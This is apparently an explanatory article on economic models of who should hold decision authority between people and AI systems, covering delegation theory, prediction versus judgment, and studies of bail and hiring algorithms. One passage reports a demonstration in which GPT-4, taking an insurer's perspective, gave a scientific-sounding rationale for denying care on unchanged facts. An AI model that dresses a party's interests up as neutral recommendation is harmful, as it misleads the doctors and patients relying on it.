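# Economic models of allocating decision authority between humans and AI systems

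## What it means to give a human or an AI the decision

Economists use models of decision authority to study who should make the final choice when a person and an AI system can both contribute to it. These models grew out of older research on delegation inside firms, where an owner must either make a decision or leave it to a subordinate.

A company receives several hundred applications for a job. Its AI system reads each application and estimates the probability that the applicant would do well. A hiring manager also reads the applications and interviews some of the applicants. The company is the principal, the person or organisation whose goals the decision should serve and who chooses the decision-maker. The manager is the human agent, who works for the principal, may have their own aims, and bears the burden of their own effort. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice,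 in this case who gets the job.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use a hiring manager as one example. The manager may notice things about an applicant that no CV contains, but may also want to discriminate by race or gender. The AI has no such private motive, but it cannot use information that nobody has digitised, and its training data may have biased it.

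### The possible arrangements

The company can choose among five arrangements.

- Human alone: the manager decides without seeing the AI's prediction.
- AI assistance: the manager sees the prediction and then decides, with the right to override it.
- Selective automation: the AI decides some applications, for example those with very low scores, and the manager decides the rest.
- Full automation: the AI decides every application.
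- AI decision with human advice: the manager submits a rating from the interview, and the software combines it with its own estimate and makes the choice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) treats the first four as settings of a single policy. For each value of the AI's prediction, the designer chooses whether to automate the decision or hand it to a person, and how much of the prediction that person sees. If a company hands over every case and shows none of the predictions, the human decides alone. Under selective automation, the company can give or withhold AI assistance on the remaining cases.

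They leave the fifth arrangement out of their design problem because people may report strategically. For example, a manager who favors one applicant and expects the software to give the interview rating only a third of the weight has a reason to submit a ten when their honest rating is a seven.

### Formal and real authority

The right to decide does not guarantee control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the model that most later work builds on, which has a principal and a subordinate but no AI. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely influence, and top executives often approve projects that their divisions have already chosen.

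The model can be explained as a hiring problem between a company's owner and its manager. Several candidates look identical until someone investigates them. The owner's favourite would bring the owner a profit of B. The manager's favourite would bring the manager a private benefit of b, perhaps by being pleasant to work with or making the manager look good. The owner receives αB if the manager's favourite gets the job, and the manager receives βb if the owner's favourite does. The shares α and β measure congruence, and each is greater than zero and at most one. Hiring nobody gives each side zero. Each side also faces at least one candidate bad enough that it would never pick blindly.

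The owner first either keeps formal authority or gives it to the manager. Both then investigate. The manager learns everything about all the candidates with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The owner also learns everything or nothing, with probability E of learning everything. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. Whoever lacks formal authority then reports as much as they like to the other, who makes the choice.

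Suppose the owner has kept formal authority. An informed owner picks their own favourite and has no use for the manager's advice. An uninformed owner is in a weaker position. The manager, if informed, will propose the manager's favourite, and the owner knows it. Accepting still brings αB on average, though, while refusing brings zero and a blind pick risks the disaster. The owner therefore accepts, and real authority has passed to the manager. The owner's expected payoff is

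E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the owner's effort.

If the manager holds formal authority, the manager's information counts first and the owner's favourite gets the job only when the manager has learned nothing:

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − the cost of the owner's effort.

At equal levels of effort, the first expression exceeds the second by e·E·(1 − α)·B. Formal authority is worth something only when both sides are informed and prefer different options. If each side has a 50% chance of being informed, B is 100, and α is 0.8, then keeping the right to decide is worth just 5.

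Effort depends on who holds authority, and this creates the central trade-off. When the owner can overrule, the manager's research is useful to the manager only if the owner has learned nothing, so its expected benefit is (1 − E)b. A manager with formal authority can always use what they find. Their expected benefit rises to (1 − βE)b, where βEb is what they would have received anyway by accepting the owner's suggestion. Delegation therefore makes the manager work harder, but it also makes the owner investigate less, which further reduces the owner's control.

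Which effect is larger depends on the parameter values. Suppose B and b are both 100, β is 0.5, and effort costs the owner 75E² and the manager 62.5e². Each side would then choose the following effort levels.

| Congruence (α) | Who holds formal authority | Owner informed (E) | Manager informed (e) | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Owner | 42% | 47% | 50.4 |
| 0.8 | Manager | 18% | 73% | 60.7 |
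| 0.5 | Owner | 55% | 36% | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | Manager | 18% | 73% | 38.8 |

If the manager is fairly trustworthy, the owner gains by giving up the right to decide. When the options the manager prefers are worth only half as much to the owner as those the owner prefers, the manager's extra initiative no longer makes up for the loss of control. Aghion and Tirole also expect principals to keep the decisions they know well from experience, because a subordinate's initiative adds little in those cases.

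Real authority can shift to the manager while the owner keeps the formal right to decide. An overloaded owner with many vacancies to fill investigates each less thoroughly and endorses more proposals. Urgency has the same effect. An uninformed owner has reason to approve the manager's proposal only if it is better for the owner than no hire at all. Where a proposal might lose money, Aghion and Tirole note that the owner can withhold approval until the manager produces evidence that it will not.

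People do not handle this trade-off as the model predicts. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, 2010) describes a laboratory version of the model in which participants strongly tended to keep authority even when delegating would have served their material interest. More loss-averse participants held on to it more. The published article (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) also reports that the parties in control put in too much effort and that a large percentage of subordinates put in too little. An organisation's reluctance to hand over a decision, to a person or to a machine, is therefore weak evidence that it benefits from keeping the decision.

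The distinction also applies to AI. A manager who has one afternoon to review three hundred files, with a score beside each name, is in the position of the uninformed owner and will mostly follow the scores. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off. The vendor that trained the system also influences the decision, because it has set limits on what the system will recommend, and the company using it cannot change them. Athey and colleagues change the original model by replacing the owner's own investigation with an AI that finds the best option with probability E and requires no effort.

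### What someone who used the information correctly would do

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a party knows everything or nothing. A hiring manager and an AI usually each have some of the relevant information. The natural standard for combining what they have is the Bayesian benchmark, the decision someone would make by using all the available information according to the rules of probability.

Suppose a company has 100 applicants, half of whom would do the job well, and can hire as many as it wants. The AI correctly classifies 80% of the good applicants and 80% of the poor ones. The manager, after an interview, correctly classifies 70% of each group, and the manager's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. A good hire is worth 10 to the company and a poor one costs it 20. Economists call the task of determining these two values judgment. With these values, the company should expect to gain from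 hiring an applicant only when the probability that the applicant is good exceeds two-thirds.

| AI's verdict | Manager's verdict | Good applicants | Poor applicants | Probability of being good | Value of hiring the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 28 | 3 | 90% | +220 |
| Good | Poor | 12 | 7 | 63% | −20 |
| Poor | Good | 7 | 12 | 37% | −170 |
| Poor | Poor | 3 | 28 | 10% | −530 |

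If the AI decides alone, it hires the first two groups and earns the company 200. If the manager decides alone, the manager hires the first and third groups and earns the company 50. A manager who sees the AI's verdict and weighs it correctly hires only the first group and earns the company 220.

Combining information can matter far more than this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which may be enough to justify a treatment that neither flag could justify alone.

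Free information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly. This theorem is usually credited to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Without the evidence, a person must pick one action to cover everything it might have shown, whereas with it they can pick the best action for each possible finding, and the original action is always still available. Expected utility therefore cannot fall, and it rises unless the same action is best whatever the evidence shows.

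Applied to the hiring case, the argument implies that AI assistance can do at least as well as the other arrangements in which the manager or the AI decides. A manager who sees the AI's verdict can ignore it, which matches the manager deciding alone, or copy it every time, which matches the AI deciding alone. The manager can also match selective automation by copying the AI on exactly the cases the company would have automated. AI assistance would be no better than the fifth arrangement if the manager reported honestly and the software used the report correctly, because the same information would then lead to the same choice whoever made it.

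Any argument for another arrangement must therefore identify a condition of the theorem that fails. One condition is that the manager uses the AI's information correctly. A manager who hires everyone favoured by either side takes the first three groups and earns 30, less than the manager would have earned with no AI at all. Amin and colleagues calculate the effect of assistance as what the AI's information would add if someone used it perfectly, minus what the person loses by using it badly. In this example, the effect is 170 minus 190, a net loss of 20. The manager might never notice the loss, because Good's theorem concerns expected utility calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. To use the information perfectly, the manager would have to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable their own impressions are, and how far the two overlap.

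Real experts fall short of this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information (what the human knows about a case and the AI does not) did.

The theorem also assumes that information is free, but interviews have a cost. In the example, the manager's verdict changes the outcome only for the 50 applicants whom the AI favours, and it improves the company's result by 20 in total. If each of those interviews costs more than 0.4, full automation is better. If they cost less, the company should still let the AI reject the other 50 applicants without an interview.

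The person doing the work may weigh the effort involved differently than the company does. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out, and shows that a rational person may accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate. If they gain 1 for a correct decision and lose 1 for a wrong one, raising their accuracy from 80% to 90% by working the problem out is worth 0.2 to them. If avoiding that effort is worth 0.3 to them, they will follow the AI.

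Finally, the theorem guarantees a gain only in terms of the decision-maker's own aims. A manager who wants to hire a friend can use a better prediction to do so more effectively, and the company may be worse off.

A company designing its hiring process would face these problems in order. It must first separate the prediction about an applicant from the judgment of what a good or bad hire is worth. Then it must measure what the manager and the AI each know, and find out whether the manager gives the AI's predictions the right weight. Next it must consider effort, including the possibility that a less reliable AI would serve the company better, and then the aims of the manager and the AI. The company can choose which applications to automate and how to pay the people who check the AI's work only after these steps. It will need to revise its choices as AI systems learn more about what it wants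 and as the skills of people and AI change.

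## Separating prediction from judgment

When a bank's software flags a card payment as suspicious, the bank must approve or block it. The right choice depends on how likely the payment is to be fraudulent and on what the bank would lose by approving a fraud or turning away a genuine customer. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use this example to separate prediction, which gives information about the state (the unknown facts that affect the outcome), from judgment, which means working out the payoff of each action in each state. They treat recent progress in AI as better and cheaper prediction, and assume that judgment requires a person and takes time.

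Suppose approving a genuine payment is worth 100 to the bank, approving a fraud is worth 0, and blocking is worth 60 in either case. Compared with the better choice, blocking a genuine payment costs the bank 40 and approving a fraud costs it 60. The bank should block whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. A bank that had never worked out these costs might not know whether to approve a payment with an estimated 30% probability of fraud.

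If the AI predicted perfectly, the bank would approve every genuine payment and block every fraud, so it would need neither the figures nor judgment. The chapter's formal model covers a harder problem, in which the decision-maker can know the state and still not know which action is better.

### The model

There are two states, θ₁ and θ₂, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. A safe action pays S in both. A risky action pays either R or r in each state, where R > S > r, and the decision-maker does not know in advance which. Before the decision-maker has thought about the payoffs, the probability that the risky action pays R is v in each state, independently of the other.

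In the card example, blocking is the safe action and approving is the risky one. Suppose the payment looks odd because the cardholder either has lent the card to a relative or is buying from a merchant that attracts many complaints. Even if the bank knows which explanation is correct, someone still has to decide whether to approve the payment by considering who would bear the loss in a dispute and how much the customer's business is worth.

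Agrawal and colleagues make two assumptions about the payoffs:

- vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S, so a person who has done no thinking chooses the safe action.
- μR + (1 − μ)r ≤ S, and likewise with the states reversed, so the risky action is not worth taking if it is good in one state, bad in the other, and the state is unknown.

Judgment costs time. In each period spent thinking about one state, the decision-maker works out the payoff with probability λ. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is below 1. Thinking until the answer comes therefore multiplies the expected payoff by

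λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / [1 − (1 − λ)δ].

If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, then λ̂ is 0.91, and the delay reduces the value by 9%. A λ̂ close to 1 means judgment is quick.

Prediction without judgment is worth nothing in this model. A bank that learns the explanation but has not thought about it still expects only vR + (1 − v)r from approving, so it blocks and gets S. With both prediction and judgment, the bank thinks only about the state that has actually arisen and expects

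λ̂[vR + (1 − v)S].

Without prediction, the bank should think about the likelier state first. If approving turns out to be bad there, it should block at once, because the second assumption means that nothing it could learn about the other state would change its choice. If approving turns out to be good there, the bank has two options. It can approve immediately, a strategy the chapter calls J1, or it can go on to think about the other state, which the chapter calls J2. The expected payoffs are

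J1: λ̂{v[μR + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r)] + (1 − v)S}

J2: λ̂{vλ̂[vR + (1 − v)S] + (1 − v)S}.

When R = 100, S = 60, r = 0 and v = μ = 1/2, blocking without thought gives 60, J1 gives 67.5λ̂, J2 gives λ̂(40λ̂ + 30), and judgment with a perfect prediction gives 80λ̂.

| Speed of judgment (λ̂) | Best strategy without prediction | Payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Value of prediction |
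|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Block | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Block | 60.0 | 64.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.92 | J1 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.96 | J2 | 65.7 | 76.8 | 11.1 |
| 1.00 | J2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |

Prediction and judgment are complements if having more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. To find out which they are, Agrawal and colleagues let the AI identify the state with probability e. The value of a higher e is the gap between the payoff with prediction and the payoff without it. When the bank would otherwise use J1, that gap grows with λ̂ at the rate

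v{R − [μR + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r)]},

which is always positive. When the bank would otherwise use J2, the rate is

v{R − 2λ̂[vR + (1 − v)S]},

which is negative wherever J2 is the best strategy, provided r is not below zero. The reason is that prediction saves the bank from thinking about a state that never arises. A bank that thinks fast enough to consider both states anyway gains twice from faster thinking, and so has less need of the prediction.

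The chapter's abstract describes prediction and judgment as complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. The proposition also sets an upper limit on λ̂, above which they are no longer complements. In the example, judgment is too slow to be worth using when λ̂ is below 0.75. Prediction and judgment are complements when λ̂ is between 0.75 and about 0.94, and substitutes when it is higher.

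### Complexity and judgment worked out in advance

Real payments have far more than two possible explanations. Without prediction, the bank must choose one action to cover all of them, and the more explanations there are, the less likely one action is to suit them all. Thinking then achieves little, so the bank falls back on a default.

Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to N states. The AI can identify the first m of them and cannot tell the rest apart. Judgment is useful only in the states the AI can identify, so it becomes more valuable as m rises and less valuable as N grows with m fixed.

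Whether a person must supply that judgment depends on whether anyone has already worked it out. If the bank knows the best action for the first k states, it can write those actions into the machine. With μᵢ as the probability of state i, the expected payoff is

(μ₁ + … + μₖ)[vR + (1 − v)S] + λ̂(μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ)[vR + (1 − v)S] + (μₘ₊₁ + … + μ_N)S.

λ̂ appears only in the middle term because that is the only case in which someone has to stop and think. The result is selective automation, with AI assisting people in the remaining cases. With the payoffs above and a λ̂ of 0.9, a bank might divide 1,000 flagged payments as follows.

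| Explanation of the payment | Payments | Who decides | Average value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI identifies it and the bank has a rule for it | 600 | AI | 80 |
| The AI identifies it but the bank has no rule | 250 | Human | 72 |
| The AI cannot identify it | 150 | AI, which blocks | 60 |

The total is 75,000. If a better AI identifies the explanation for 100 more payments, the total rises by 1,200 and people decide 350 payments instead of 250. If the bank instead writes rules for 100 of the payments that people now decide, the total rises by 800 and people decide 150. Both changes could be called "better AI", but they have opposite effects on the amount of human work.

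A rule saves 8 on each payment it covers. If writing one takes work worth 400, it is worthwhile only when the same explanation comes up more than 50 times. Common cases therefore suit automation, and people keep the cases that are rare but still identifiable. Agrawal and colleagues offer this division as speculation. Their basic model assumes that each judgment applies to only one decision, so it does not explain how a bank accumulates rules.

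Their treatment of the remaining 150 payments contradicts the common view that people have the advantage in the most complex tasks. If nobody can tell what is going on, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can, provided the person has no contextual information. An employee who can phone the cardholder may learn the explanation that the AI missed, so that case should go to the employee.

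*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) argues that full automation may become less likely as AI tools improve, because it requires the organisation to specify all judgment beforehand, and the judgment this rules out becomes more valuable. In one example, a physician can find a treatment for a diagnosed condition with probability α. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, a wrong one does harm of 50, and an AI raises diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 90%. If the physician works as hard as before, the AI adds 30α to the expected payoff, or 27 if α is 0.9 and 6 if α is 0.2. But the physician may put in less effort with the tool. If that cancels the gain in accuracy, the tool no longer adds more for physicians with better judgment.

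### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) study a narrower kind of judgment, the ability to notice something about a case that nobody described in advance. The choice is between a safe action and a risky one that yields R in a good state and r in a bad state. The two states are equally likely, and without information about which one holds, the safe action is better. The AI reveals the state with probability e.

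In the good state, the risky action may also have a hidden opportunity, which adds Δ to its payoff, or a hidden cost, which subtracts Δ. Each occurs with probability ρ/2. Δ is large enough that an opportunity justifies the risky action even when the state is unknown, and a cost makes the safe action better even when the state is known to be good. The person notices an opportunity with probability λ_g and a cost with probability λ_b.

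Suppose half of 1,000 flagged payments are fraudulent, and the payoffs are again 100, 60 and 0. Approving a genuine payment would be worth 150 in a tenth of all cases, perhaps because the customer is about to move a large deposit to the bank. It would be worth only 50 in another tenth, perhaps because the merchant is close to bankruptcy and the bank would have to refund the customer.

| Kind of judgment | Gain with no prediction | Gain with perfect prediction |
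|---|---|---|
| Noticing every hidden opportunity | 1,500 | 0 |
| Noticing every hidden cost | 0 | 500 |

With no prediction, the bank blocks every payment, so noticing a hidden cost changes nothing. Noticing an opportunity leads it to approve 100 payments that are worth 75 each on average instead of 60. With perfect prediction, the bank approves all 500 genuine payments. Noticing an opportunity then changes nothing, because the bank would have approved those payments anyway, but noticing hidden costs saves 10 on each of 50 payments.

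Better prediction therefore substitutes for judgment about hidden opportunities and complements judgment about hidden costs. If a person is equally good at noticing both, better prediction raises the value of that ability only when S − r is more than twice R − S. In the example, S − r is 60 and twice R − S is 80, so the total value of judgment falls from 1,500 to 500.

In a workshop presentation of the paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) apply the result to radiology. The safe action is an invasive examination, and the risky one is to wait and see whether symptoms develop. As predictions from scans improve, doctors can wait more often, and the useful skill becomes noticing why a particular patient should not wait.

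The person's judgment can also affect how an organisation should design the AI. Suppose the AI can give predictions more often only by making more mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues find that if Δ is at least R − r, a person who is better at noticing hidden costs should get more frequent but less reliable predictions, because avoiding those costs limits the damage from the AI's errors. Their 2019 chapter states that better judgment about payoffs has the opposite effect, making accuracy matter more than frequency. An organisation therefore needs to know which kind of judgment its staff provide before deciding how cautious the AI should be.

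### Leaving decisions to the machine when attention is limited

In all these examples, the person has time to look at every case. Agrawal and colleagues also consider a decision-maker responsible for many kinds of case, each with its own Δ, who becomes worse at noticing hidden costs as they monitor more kinds. If the person does not monitor a kind of case, the AI has real authority over it, like the subordinate of an overloaded owner in Aghion and Tirole's model. Unlike the subordinate, the AI has no aims of its own, and its predictions do not get worse when it covers more cases.

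Suppose a bank's analyst is responsible for three categories of 1,000 flagged payments each, and the AI predicts fraud perfectly. The other figures are as before, but the hidden cost is 50 in the first category, 60 in the second and 100 in the third. Noticing every hidden cost would save the bank 500, 1,000 and 3,000 respectively.

| Categories the analyst reviews | Share of hidden costs noticed | Total saving |
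|---|---|---|
| Third only | 90% | 2,700 |
| Second and third | 80% | 3,200 |
| All three | 60% | 2,700 |

The analyst should review two categories and leave the first to the AI. Reviewing the first as well would save 300 there but lose 800 in the others. The paper's general result is that the person should leave the decision to the AI when Δ is below a cut-off value, and that even at the cut-off the person would make better decisions than the AI. An auditor who finds a mistake the analyst would have caught has therefore not shown that the analyst should have reviewed that category.

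The cut-off depends on the mix of cases. If the third category had 3,000 payments instead of 1,000, reviewing it alone would save 8,100, while reviewing both it and the second would save only 8,000, so the analyst should stop reviewing the second. Agrawal and colleagues interpret such a shift towards cases with a high Δ as an increase in complexity, so greater complexity can widen the range of cases over which the AI has real authority. Better prediction could move the cut-off either way. It makes noticing hidden costs more valuable in every category, which may justify either reviewing more categories or reviewing fewer of them more carefully.

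The paper also assumes that human judgment is correct whenever someone applies it, though Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgment has biases. If the analyst sometimes sees hidden costs that do not exist, the case for leaving decisions to the AI is stronger.

### Can an organisation really keep the two apart?

The organisational economist Andrea Prat welcomes the distinction in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), a response published in the same volume as the 2019 chapter, because nearly all economists and computer scientists assume that the decision-maker already knows the payoffs. Prat gives the example of university admissions. An AI trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university does not know how admitting people with high grades affects what it ultimately wants, such as graduates who add to its reputation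 and finances.

In this example, somebody chose to predict grades, and that choice was already a judgment about what matters. Similarly, a bank could train its AI to predict which payments investigators would confirm as fraud or which payments customers will dispute. Disputes are easier to measure, but they leave out fraud against people who rarely check their statements. A bank that predicts disputes has therefore valued those losses at zero before the economic model's judgment stage begins. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the choice of what to predict.

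Prat connects that choice to how organisations set goals for their leaders. A goal close to a prediction problem, such as admitting students who will get high grades, makes performance easy to measure but may have little to do with the organisation's purpose. A broader goal fits the purpose better but gives a weaker incentive to perform.

Prat adds that people react to the AI. Fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts using a new detector, and applicants change what they write once a university changes its criteria. Past data cannot show how people will behave under a system that does not yet exist. Because the state depends on what the bank does, the bank must predict the effects of its own decision rule.

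Values can also enter through training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways of building the AI. The bank can penalise missed frauds more heavily during training, so that its preferences shape the scores, or it can train the AI to produce calibrated probabilities and then apply its own threshold, such as the 40% calculated earlier. The two methods could lead to identical decisions if the heavier penalty did not affect what the AI learned, but in practice weighted training can pull scores together. A payment with a 30% probability of fraud and one with a 50% probability might receive almost the same score, and no threshold could then separate them.

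Gans proves that, under certain conditions, learning probabilities first does at least as well as building in preferences, for any decision that depends on the same yes-or-no fact. It also makes it easier to adjust decisions when costs change. If the bank starts confirming blocked payments by text message, and the cost of blocking a genuine one falls from 40 to 15, the threshold drops to 15/(15 + 60), or 20%, with no retraining. The main condition is that building in preferences reduces the reward for learning finer distinctions, and Gans shows that some common weighting schemes do not meet it. Building in preferences can also work better when people find probabilities hard to use, because the AI does the calculation for them. The theorem takes the fact to be predicted as given, so it does not solve the problem with Prat's grades.

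A system that recommends an action does not separate prediction from judgment. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School asked the language model GPT-4 to take the perspective of a health insurer's representative. The model gave a scientific rationale for denying care, although the patient and the facts had not changed. A doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how much of it is prediction and how much reflects someone's interests.

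Humans can lack judgment too. In the model, the payoffs exist and a person discovers them by thinking. Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making in Health Care*, point out that patients often have no settled preferences about treatment outcomes, and that doctors help to form them. Recommending what similar patients chose assumes that those patients chose well, and relying on an expert's advice replaces the patient's preferences with the expert's. Bundorf and Polyakova therefore expect AI to complement many physicians as long as its ability to predict what patients want remains limited, though that limitation may not last.

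## Measuring what the human and the AI each know

An organisation that has worked out what each outcome is worth still has to find out what information its staff and its AI each have about a case. Comparing how often each is right can be misleading, because a person who is wrong more often than the AI may still notice things that the AI misses.

Much of the research on this problem concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The main question is whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. Researchers call either outcome pretrial misconduct.

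Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released. An AI classifies 80% of defendants correctly, and two judges each classify 65% correctly. Judge A has only the information the AI has and departs from its classification at random in a quarter of cases. Judge B learns things at the hearing that are not in the file, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's verdict | Judge's verdict | Probability of misconduct (Judge A) | Probability of misconduct (Judge B) |
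|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Low risk | 20% | 12% |
| Low risk | High risk | 20% | 32% |
| High risk | Low risk | 80% | 68% |
| High risk | High risk | 80% | 88% |

The judges are equally accurate, and both are less accurate than the AI, but only Judge B has contextual information. Whether that information is useful depends on the payoffs. If releasing someone who commits misconduct is three times as bad as needlessly detaining someone, the court should detain anyone whose probability of misconduct exceeds 25%. Judge B's verdict then changes the decision for 205 defendants whom the AI would release, but for none of the 500 whom it rates as high risk. Detaining the 205 prevents misconduct by 65 people and needlessly jails 140, for a net gain equivalent to avoiding 55 needless detentions. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and Judge B's verdict never changes the decision.

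Without the AI, Judge B's verdicts would not improve the court's decisions. Even the defendants Judge B considers safe have a 35% probability of misconduct, which is above the 25% threshold, so a court relying on Judge B alone should detain everyone, as it would with no information. Amin and colleagues make the corresponding point about AI systems. A better score on a standard benchmark is evidence that the AI's prediction is more valuable alone, but the value of AI assistance depends on the human's and the AI's information together.

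### Outcomes that nobody observes

A real court could not fill in that table, because it never learns what the detained defendants would have done. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are visible only for the cases the human let through. A company has the same problem with the applicants it rejects.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 100 of them, and 20 of those released commit misconduct. The court's records fit both of the following explanations.

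| Why the judge detained the other 100 | How many of them would have committed misconduct | Total misconduct if the AI released all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason related to risk | 20 | 40 |
| Warning signs at the hearing | 60 | 80 |

An AI trained on the released defendants would predict a 20% probability of misconduct for people with this file. If the second explanation is true, the correct figure for the whole group is 40%. Testing the AI on other defendants whom the judge released would not reveal the error.

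### The New York bail study and what followed

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem using records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct and used the fact that courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

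Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 whom the AI rates as riskiest. This leaves two groups of 800 with known outcomes. If 100 people in the AI's group and 130 in the strict judge's group committed misconduct, the AI was better at choosing whom to detain.

In one of the study's simulations, the AI could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about things the AI does not predict, such as racial inequity or violent crime in particular. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime could fall while racial disparities also fell. But their simulation compared judges with an AI that replaced them, so it did not show that the judges had no useful information.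 The AI in the earlier example would also beat Judge B.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Where those mistakes occurred, replacing judges with an algorithm gave better results than the existing system.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look unskilled just for being lenient. To estimate the missing outcomes, they again relied on the near-random assignment of cases. Suppose that, among defendants the algorithm would release, judges who release 80% see misconduct in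 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it about equally often and used the information in the file in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Giving every judge in a court the right to override, or giving it to none, would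 therefore be the wrong choice for some of them.

A randomised trial can measure whether AI assistance helps without estimating the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain the method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants without seeing a risk score, and 100 of them commit misconduct. With the score, the judge releases 720 of another 1,000, and 90 commit misconduct. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so each contains about the same number of people who would commit misconduct if released. With the score, the judge must therefore have detained about 10 more of them. The judge also released 30 more defendants who committed no misconduct (630 instead of 600), so the score led to about 40 more correct decisions in total.

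In their own trial, the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. This does not contradict the New York result, because the trial tested a different algorithm and only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a trial of this kind can also mismeasure the effect of a full roll-out. The judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing from half the cases, but follow it if it came with every case. The judge's response could also depend on the share of defendants the AI flags as high risk and the number of mistakes the judge sees it make.

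Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The gains simulated for New York show what might be possible if the AI made the decision, but they poorly predict what happens when judges receive its advice.

### Testing for information that the AI lacks

An organisation can test directly whether its experts know something the AI does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from the hypothesis that they do not:

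Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's decision and X is the information available to the AI. The hypothesis is that the expert's decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same X.

The test pairs cases that have the same X, or nearly so. It swaps the two expert decisions in each pair with probability one half, counts the errors across all pairs, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the experts' real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the experts must have used information outside X.

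Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors were right about 55% of the patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

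The score looks at least as accurate as the doctors. But the researchers also examined 1,000 pairs of patients who had the same values for all nine facts in the score. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of those pairs, whereas guessing would have picked that patient in about 22. They may have asked about things the score leaves out, such as blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

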